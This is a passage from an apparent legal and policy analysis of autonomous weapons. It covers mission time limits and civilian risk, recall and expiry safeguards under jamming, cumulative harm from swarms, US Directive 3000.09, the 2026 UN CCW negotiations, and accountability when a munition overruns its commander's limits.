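With a two-hour limit, the statement "the area is clear" will more likely than not become false before the mission ends. A commander who accepts a 10 per cent risk has in effect set a limit of just under 13 minutes. At 5 per cent, the limit would be about six minutes. An operator who extends the mission from 15 minutes to 30 because the munition still has fuel almost doubles the risk that the commander accepted, and so changes the legal judgement.

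Elapsed time has to be measured from the last observation, which may be well before activation. If the drone last saw the area at 09:40, the operator activated the munition at 10:00 and the search lasts 30 minutes, the observation will be 50 minutes old by the end. The chance that a vehicle has entered is then 34 per cent, rather than the 22 per cent calculated for the 30-minute search alone. A munition activated at launch may also spend 20 minutes flying to the hills, and that time has to be included.

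These percentages give the chance that the assumption of an empty area has failed, not the chance that a civilian dies. To kill one, the munition would still have to mistake the vehicle for a launcher or strike a launcher near it, and the vehicle may have left by then. If each vehicle crosses the area in six minutes, the chance of finding one there at a given moment never rises above about 5 per cent. If drivers park and work in the fields all day, the chance keeps rising as in the table. A commander therefore needs to know how long vehicles stay as well as how often they come.

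The average may be unreliable. Suppose it comes from a drone that watched for four hours and counted two vehicles. With so few observations, the 95 per cent upper bound on the true rate is about 1.6 vehicles an hour. At that rate, the risk after 15 minutes would be about 33 per cent instead of 12 per cent.

Real traffic also tends to cluster, partly because people travel at similar times. An average of one vehicle every two hours is twelve a day, and if all twelve drive to market between 07:00 and 09:00, the chance of meeting at least one in any 15 minutes of that period is 78 per cent. At noon it may be close to zero. A 15-minute limit would be much too long in the morning and needlessly short at midday.

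People also travel together, especially when they are fleeing. If vehicles come in groups of five, and a group arrives every ten hours on average, the average is still 0.5 vehicles an hour. The chance of any arrival within two hours falls from 63 per cent to 18 per cent, but when a group comes, the people in five vehicles are in danger at once. A commander who looks only at the probability would think this area safer, although just as many vehicles enter it on average.

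The attack can also change the traffic. After the first explosion, ambulances and relatives may drive towards the smoke while other families drive away from it. Arrivals before the first strike are therefore a poor guide to arrivals before the second. This is a good reason to make a munition with several warheads stop after one strike and wait for a new observation, at least where people live nearby.

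### Keeping the judgement current

A short time limit is one way to deal with change, but it reduces the chance of finding a launcher. Staff can combine it with other methods, some of which depend on communications much more than others.

| Method | Communications needed in flight | What jamming does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short mission | None | Nothing | The weapon has less time to find its target. |
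| Expiry time | None, if the weapon has its own clock | Nothing, but false satellite signals could mislead a clock that relies on them | The facts may change before the time runs out. |
| Fresh surveillance | A link from the sensor to the staff, and another to the weapon | Staff see nothing, or see the problem and cannot act | It covers only what the sensor can see. |
| Alert to a supervisor | A link in both directions | The alert or the reply does not arrive | The weapon must detect that something is wrong. |
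| Recall | One short message to the weapon | The weapon carries on | Someone must notice the change in time. |
| Self-deactivation | None | Nothing | It reacts only to events the designers foresaw. |
| No attack without current information | Regular updates to the weapon | The weapon stops attacking | The enemy can protect its launchers by jamming. |

Fresh surveillance helps only if it leads to a recall, a smaller area or a new instruction, and a failure at any step in that process can make it useless. For example, a surveillance drone may send perfect images to headquarters while the munition, on a different frequency, receives nothing.

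The first two methods and self-deactivation keep working under jamming because they need no contact, but they receive little or no new information during the flight. The Harpy can respond to a change without a link, since it aborts automatically when a radar stops transmitting. However, it checks only the radar and does not detect people who may have gathered nearby.

Recall and regular updates may use the same radio, but without a signal from the operator, a munition that relies on recall continues, while one that relies on updates stops. Suppose the operator gives an updates-based munition permission to attack for five minutes at a time, and renews it only after looking at new images of the whole area. On the figures above, the risk that a vehicle has entered since she last looked never exceeds about 4 per cent, even if the mission lasts two hours. If jamming starts one minute after a renewal,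 the munition can attack for four more minutes and then has to stop.

This works only if the permission is timed from the last observation. If it is timed from when she presses a button, she can keep the mission going with images that are half an hour old. She could also start pressing the button out of habit, as a hurried reviewer might approve a target after twenty seconds.

Commanders can object to a munition that stops whenever it loses its link. Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because they can operate where the enemy blocks communications. Stopping the munition removes much of this advantage, and a cheap jammer might protect a whole battery of launchers. The objection has some force over a closed stretch of sea, where users can show that little will change in half an hour and could reasonably give permission for the full half hour. Over farmland, it mainly shows that the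 attack needed supervision, which the users can no longer provide.

The ICRC points out that states agreed in 1907 on rules requiring automatic contact mines at sea to become harmless when their users lose control of them. For autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise, it now wants the self-destruct mechanism to have a backup that deactivates the weapon when it no longer serves its military purpose. Without the backup, a failed self-destruct mechanism could leave a live warhead that endangers whoever finds it.

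Besides blocking messages, an enemy might send a false recall, or replay an old permission to keep a munition active over a position the enemy has left. Recall messages and permissions therefore need authentication, and each permission needs a unique number and a time stamp so that the munition rejects a copy. The enemy can still jam the link, but these measures make it more likely that interference leaves the munition with no new instruction, which staff can plan for, rather than a convincing false one.

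### Drones that finish an attack without their link

The war in Ukraine has made losing the link to a drone an everyday problem. Pilots fly many attack drones by video feed, and jamming or terrain can cut the radio signal in the last few hundred metres as the drone descends. Developers have responded with software that tracks a target in the camera image and steers the drone into it after the signal is lost.

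A drone does not become an autonomous weapon system just because it continues to its target after losing its link to the pilot. Suppose a pilot marks a particular military truck on the screen and loses contact when the drone is 500 metres from it. At 25 metres a second, the drone reaches the truck 20 seconds later. The pilot selected the truck, and the software only follows it. The ICRC also holds that autonomy in locking on to a predefined target is not enough to meet its definition of an autonomous weapon system.

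Now suppose the link fails before the pilot finds a truck, and the drone goes on to search the road for anything that resembles one. This drone selects its own target, even though the pilot chose "military trucks" earlier. CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the UN experts' draft of December 2025, provides that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. Sari reports that under the June 2026 version, a weapon falls outside the definition only if the attackers themselves choose the "specific target or group of targets".

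The legal judgement is also much less likely to become outdated during the first drone's 20-second dive than during a half-hour search. At the invented rate of one vehicle every two hours, the chance that a civilian vehicle enters is about 0.3 per cent during the dive and 22 per cent during the search. The first drone's pilot still cannot cancel the attack if someone runs up to the truck, but is in a similar position to a soldier who has fired an ordinary missile.

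A drone can switch from a target that a person chose to one that its software selected without anyone noticing. For example, the marked truck may drive behind some trees, where the tracker loses it, and the software may then lock on to a similar truck that comes out on the far side. According to Sari, the Norwegian manual requires an attacker who loses sight of a targeted person to identify that person again. A sensible equivalent for a drone without a link would be to abandon the attack whenever the track breaks. Designers would have to make the software detect a break, which is difficult because the tracker's confidence may stay just as high after it switches trucks.

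The phrase "group of targets" also leaves some uncertainty. If a pilot marks a column of three military trucks and the software picks one, the drone would probably fall outside the June definition. But if the column spreads out along two kilometres of road and a civilian lorry joins it, someone has to decide whether it is still the group the pilot marked.

### Harm that adds up across several weapons

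When many weapons attack together, each strike can stay within its limit while the total expected harm exceeds what the commander approved. Suppose a commander accepts an expected total of two civilian deaths for an attack on launchers around a town, and the staff gives each of eight munitions a limit of 0.5 expected deaths per strike. If every munition strikes once at its limit, the expected total is four deaths, twice what the commander accepted.

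Total civilian harm can also grow faster than the number of strikes. For example, three roads might lead to a town's hospital, with a launcher beside each. Destroying one launcher blocks one road, so ambulances take a ten-minute detour. Destroying all three cuts the hospital off. Anyone assessing the strikes separately would count three short delays and miss the patients who die because no ambulance can reach them. The ICRC includes such indirect effects in the proportionality assessment when they are reasonably foreseeable, however far away or late they occur. Whoever approves the third strike therefore needs to know about the first two.

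Military advantage can also be overcounted. If eight strikes together would open a route for aircraft, the commander may judge each one in light of that result. But if staff enter the route's full value in eight separate assessments, they count a single benefit eight times, while counting only one strike's civilian harm in each. A commander who relies on the advantage of the whole attack should weigh it against the civilian harm from all eight strikes.

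Calling everything in the town a single target would not solve the problem either, because Additional Protocol I prohibits treating clearly separate military objectives in a town as one objective for bombardment. Boulanin and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether this rule also restricts programming an autonomous weapon to attack several distinct targets in one mission, or whether the weapon may do so if the targets belong to a larger coherent objective.

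Shared software adds another danger because it can cause all the munitions to make the same mistake. Suppose each of the eight munitions has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 34 per cent, and eight mistakes in one mission are extremely unlikely. If all eight misread the same kind of truck in the same way, there may be a 5 per cent chance that every one of them hits a civilian vehicle. The average is 0.4 wrong strikes in both cases, so a commander who sees only the average would not know that the second mission has a much higher risk of eight wrong strikes.

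Munitions that coordinate with one another may be even harder to predict. The ICRC warns that complex swarms can show emergent behaviour, which arises from the munitions' interaction and was not programmed into any one of them. Users would then have only probabilities for what the swarm might do, and the ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate its effects. It also warns that swarms aimed at people could repeatedly strike soldiers who are already wounded or trying to surrender, which might violate the prohibition on fighting so as to leave no survivors.

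The simplest safeguard is a limit on strikes for the whole group. If the commander allows four, the munitions could keep a shared count and stop attacking after the fourth, but this needs a reliable link between them. If jamming splits a group of eight munitions in two and each half's count still has four strikes left, the group could carry out eight. Staff can avoid this by dividing the strikes before launch, so that four munitions may each attack once and the others may only search. Some permitted strikes will then go unused because a munition allowed to attack never finds a launcher, but the limit holds without communications.

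A shared count of actual casualties would be less dependable than a count of expected harm, because a munition that destroys itself on impact cannot report who was standing beside the launcher, and smoke may block the next one's view. Unless another sensor is watching, the group should add up the harm that staff expected from each strike and stop when the total reaches the commander's limit. If the estimate for the first strike was too low, the later ones may be too, so a pause for new surveillance is more useful after the first strike than after the last.

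## What states require and who answers for failures

Few rules oblige an armed force to use expiry times, shared strike counts or a second reading of the settings. The best-known rule on how an autonomous weapon must follow its commander's limits is a US defence department policy, not a law. States have spent years at the United Nations trying to agree on broader rules. In 2026 they agreed on a non-binding text and two more years of work.

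### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012. It last updated the directive in 2023, according to a May 2026 Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani. Under the directive, every such weapon must let its commander and operator exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or seek further operator input before continuing.

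If the munition in the hills is following a launcher that drives out of the approved area, it has to break off the pursuit or refer the decision to the operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, it can only break off.

The rule refers to what people intend, which sets a stricter standard than following the settings they entered. A munition set for 7,200 seconds and launched late, for example, follows its settings but may still strike after noon, when the commander wanted it to stop. The operator intended it to run for two hours, and the weapon cannot detect that the two intentions differ. The directive names the commander and the operator together, as if they always intended the same thing.

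The rule also helps little when circumstances change within the limits, for example if families shelter beside a launcher, unless someone has already made the presence of civilians a limit.

"Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and American officials prefer to keep it flexible. Mako and Al-Thani explain that the human judgement needed varies with the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A defensive system against drones may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition in a city. They also say that commanders and operators must be able to override the weapon when necessary. The policy probably doesn't require this of every weapon, since one that ends an engagement by itself can meet the clause on limits without a link to an operator.

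The directive mainly governs how the department designs, tests and approves types of weapon. The review of each mission is left to the law of war, the rules of engagement and the staff. The department can also rewrite the directive. This began to matter in practice when the Pentagon resisted contract terms with the AI company Anthropic that would have restricted fully autonomous weapons, and insisted on access for "any lawful use". The Pentagon's later agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI referred to existing policy on human control. If that policy were loosened, the limits in such a contract could loosen too, unless the contract specified a particular version of the policy.

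### How Britain and Israel describe the same task

Other governments explained their approaches at the last session of the UN talks, from 31 August to 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of one afternoon. Like the UN's other transcripts, it is not an official record.

Britain described a process much like turning legal judgements into weapon settings. A person first judges the expected effects and the anticipated military advantage, as Article 57 requires. Control measures then put that judgement into practice, and they can apply to the weapon itself, the way it is used or the surroundings in which it is used. Britain also warned that focusing on one person's responsibility at one moment would miss the controls that a force builds in earlier.

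Israel said that people might exercise judgement through the system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. The Israeli and British accounts overlap a good deal, but they could treat an engineer's choices differently. If the manufacturer set the match threshold six years ago, that choice could count as part of the human judgement on Israel's account, but under the British sequence someone would still have to consider what the threshold means for the expected effects of the particular attack.

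Neither the British nor the Israeli statement specified who must approve a mission or how recent the legal judgement has to be. Both are diplomatic positions, so they are weaker evidence of what either country's headquarters does than a standing order would be.

### From the December draft to the September report

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be a treaty.

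In 2025 the chair of those talks asked delegations whether human judgement can come entirely before the weapon selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The December 2025 draft by CCW GGE LAWS did not answer this directly. It recommended that states keep such weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, including by ensuring "assessment of legal obligations by a human". It also recommended that they limit target types, duration, area and the number of engagements, and prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.

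The December draft did not contain the words predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. Participants in an online consultation in January noticed that several of them were missing (Acheson 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). By June, the chair had added a requirement that the weapon's critical functions be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The June text kept the phrase about legal assessment by a human (Sari, Lieber Institute, August).

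The July draft still had both. Human Rights Watch (2026) described paragraph 36 of the draft as providing for a chain of command in which a human can assess compliance with legal obligations and ethical considerations. The ICRC urged states to keep that paragraph's level of detail and the requirements on predictability and traceability.

The final session changed much of this. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel had objected that the old phrase encouraged people to read it as ongoing human control of the weapon. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new one.

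Delegations also disagreed about whether limits such as area and duration were duties or suggestions. The ICRC told the session that all the listed measures were required, even if their details varied, and that they already reflected military practice. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Canada did not consider the measures cumulative obligations, because states had to respond to their own circumstances. A commander who followed Canada's view could perhaps accept a large search area if the mission was very short. The ICRC would want limits on both area and duration, though it does not prescribe figures for either.

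On 3 September the chair circulated another draft. He had deleted the paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring unlawful systems, as he explained in another session of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He kept the disputed paragraph on predictability and related terms, with added explanations of the terms.

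Those terms did not survive the next two days. The group adopted its report by consensus at a meeting that officially took place on 4 September and ended in the early hours of the 5th. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed:

- the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
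- the references to design and development
- the reference to ethical considerations
- the wider reference to international law, leaving only IHL

It attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the scope a little differently when he presented the report at the preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said it requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That phrase could also cover law outside IHL, such as human rights obligations that continue during a war.

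The chair also said the report requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. This requirement partly replaces the deleted words, because a commander who understands how often the munition mistakes cranes for launchers can predict its behaviour to some extent. But understanding before an attack does not produce a record afterwards, so the loss of traceability probably matters most to investigators.

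The phrase "assessment of legal obligations by a human" appears in the drafts but not in the chair's summary or the Human Rights Watch account, so those two accounts don't support citing it as the agreed rule.

Another United Nations transcript helps with the case of the drone pilot who marks a column of trucks. It records the chair explaining, shortly before adoption, that the group took a "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping that the attackers themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. A weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only a category of target and the weapon finds the members. The test also depends on what a system can do, so a drone that can search for targets on its own is not exempt just because its makers intended it mainly for guided flight.

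### Two readings of "by a human"

Sari distinguishes two readings of the phrase in the June draft. Under the first, a person must answer for the legal assessment but need not perform every part of it. Under the second, people must perform all of it themselves.

The difference would matter for a munition whose software could tell a bus full of soldiers from an ordinary bus. Under the first reading, a commander could let the software decide which buses were military objectives, if the commander had good evidence that it was reliable and answered for the result. Under the second, the commander could not do so, however accurate the software was, because that decision is a legal determination.

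Sari thinks only the first reading is tenable. The second would bring back the problem he sees in the ICRC's position, and states would be drafting rules for weapons that could never be lawful.

The wording supports the second reading more than he allows. In ordinary English, an assessment by a human is one that a human makes. The December draft also had a separate part on responsibility that said states and individuals remain accountable because accountability cannot pass to machines. If the phrase meant only that someone must answer for the assessment, it would largely repeat that part. Supporters of Sari's reading could reply that the phrase stood in a sentence about the chain of command, which concerns who is in charge, and that diplomatic texts are often repetitive.

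A longer version of the phrase, from December, offers a way out of his dilemma because it applied the human assessment "in particular with regard to the effects of the identification, selection and engagement functions". A person can assess those effects before activation without knowing which launcher the munition will find. This is close to the ICRC's view that users must judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon. The ICRC told the September session that IHL requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. The second reading would then permit some autonomous weapons, but only where users can foresee what might trigger them.

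Most governments did not address Sari's two readings in these terms, but their positions favour one or the other.

The United States says that existing law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It mainly objects to applying one fixed standard to very different weapons. The US position fits the first reading better, because it lets commanders decide how to exercise their judgement. Mako and Al-Thani doubt that this flexibility will be enough without additions such as minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for high-risk functions.

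Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wants each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and told the preparatory meeting that these weapons could reduce harm. If states choose their own methods, one could let software make an assessment that another reserves for officers, and both would claim to comply.

Türkiye joined the September consensus conditionally. It stated that the references to control and human judgement create no standard beyond IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase. It also read "must" in the report as restating only the duties each state already has. Because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, it did not want its consent to serve as evidence that the wording had become customary law.

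Bangladesh wanted people to go beyond a general legal assessment and determine, from the expected effects and circumstances of the attack, that using the weapon would be lawful. Panama argued that human control is necessary to establish who is legally responsible when something goes wrong. Singapore raised the best practical objection to the strictest demands for human control. An air defence system with seconds to react could hardly function if a person had to be able to act on a judgement throughout its operation.

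Singapore's example shows that requiring constant control would be impractical for some weapons, but it leaves open whether a person could have judged the possible effects before switching the air defence on.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By September, 76 states supported moving to treaty negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but decisions require consensus, so any party can block them. Austria said that important paragraphs had disappeared at the last minute, and that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the remaining disputes. China wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

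Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The United States and Russia opposed binding rules.

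The new mandate lets government experts develop an instrument over two years and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to the Turkish outlet Anews. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate negotiating mandate. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier, through a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee.

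The agreed mandate differs from what 163 states wanted largely because of the voting rule. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the main developers of autonomous weapons might then stay outside the treaty. For now, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon has the same duties under international law as before the conference.

### When an approved limit gets lost

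Suppose a commander approves a search until noon because soldiers will reopen the road to civilians then. The operator activates the munition at 10:30 and sets it to search for two hours. At 12:20 the munition mistakes a farm truck for a launcher and kills two people. The commander's judgement was sound, and the munition operated within its settings.

**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible in law. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The state cannot blame the software, because its soldiers launched the munition. Someone must still show a violation, which seems possible here because comparing the stop time with the order would have taken a few seconds, and the force probably failed to take that feasible precaution. But the families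 may find no court that will hear a claim against a foreign state for its conduct in war.

The commander may answer for a subordinate's wrongdoing as well as for personal decisions. Article 86 of the Protocol covers superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and who did not take all feasible measures against it. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court goes further by covering military commanders who "should have known" in the circumstances, but it requires a crime by the forces under their command. A munition cannot commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake about a clock usually has not committed one either.

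The "knew or should have known" standard therefore has limited reach. A commander who had seen reports of two earlier overruns and changed nothing could face discipline under the logic of Article 86. To convict the same commander of a war crime, prosecutors would generally have to prove intent or knowledge about the attack on civilians. Some tribunals have accepted recklessness for that crime, but the Rome Statute generally requires more.

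**The operator** is most directly connected to the error. If the screen showed "stops at 12:30" and the operator launched anyway, that is at least a failure of duty. American military law punishes neglect of duty even without intent to cause harm. If the screen showed only "7,200 seconds" and nobody had explained when the count began, much of the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure and designed the display.

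The legal adviser does not decide on the attack, and Article 82 does not require advisers to guarantee the result. An adviser who wrote "lawful only until the road opens at noon" has done the job. An adviser who knowingly gave false advice to help an unlawful attack could be an accomplice. Careless advice would more often lead to professional or military discipline.

**The developer** is the hardest party to hold responsible. An engineer who builds a confusing clock years before a war usually lacks the intent required for a war crime. Civil law may not help much either. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain claims over design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.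 The warning condition gives a company a reason to disclose that its software misidentifies cranes as launchers. The references to design and development that were deleted from the UN report would also have drawn more international attention to engineers.

### Is there an accountability gap?

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued in March that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control. Its *Statement on Box V* (2026) also insists that chains of command must always be human. The United States replies that humans remain accountable throughout because commanders set the parameters, operators monitor the weapon and legal advisers review it. The December draft listed duties that support this reply, including training, understandable interfaces and effective internal investigations.

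To test the two claims, it helps to keep the same deaths and change what people knew.

| What happened before the strike | Who could answer personally | Position of the state |
|---|---|---|
| The operator saw the wrong stop time and launched anyway. | The operator, through military discipline, or criminally if the necessary intent can be proved | Responsible |
| The commander knew of earlier overruns and did nothing. | The commander, at least through discipline | Responsible |
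| The engineer knew that the display misled users and told nobody. | The engineer or company, mainly through employment or civil law | Probably responsible if proper testing would have exposed the problem |
| Everyone took proper care, but a fault that no feasible test would have found changed the stop time. | Probably nobody | Possibly no violation, though the state could still pay the families |

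The American reply is convincing in the first two cases, because someone neglected a duty and the weapon's autonomy does not excuse them. In the third case, the duty is weaker and the person may work for a company in another country.

The claim of a gap is strongest in the fourth case, but the law already accepts some deaths for which nobody is to blame. If a hidden crack makes a bomb's fin break off and the bomb falls on a house, the crew may have done nothing wrong. Autonomous weapons could make such deaths more common, because faults in learned software are hard to find and recur in every copy.

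People can also move a case towards the last row by not asking questions. A commander who never requests reports of overruns will have little information that could prove knowledge. The "should have known" standard leaves less room than "had information" for a commander to benefit from ignorance. This stricter wording appears in the Rome Statute, but several important military powers, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel, are not parties to it.

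A gap between duties and punishment also exists without autonomous weapons. After the attack on the Kunduz hospital, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators found that the crew had not known they were striking a hospital. Autonomy would add people to such a chain of errors, some of them working years before the strike and in other countries, and each might have made only a small mistake.

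Whether existing duties cover every step therefore depends heavily on evidence. If the record shows only that the munition matched a target at 12:20 and attacked, investigators cannot tell a careless operator from a hidden fault, or distinguish between the cases in the table's four rows. They would need the order, the settings the munition received, what the operator saw on screen and any earlier reports of overruns. States can still require their own forces to keep those records, although the word "traceability" is no longer in the UN text.
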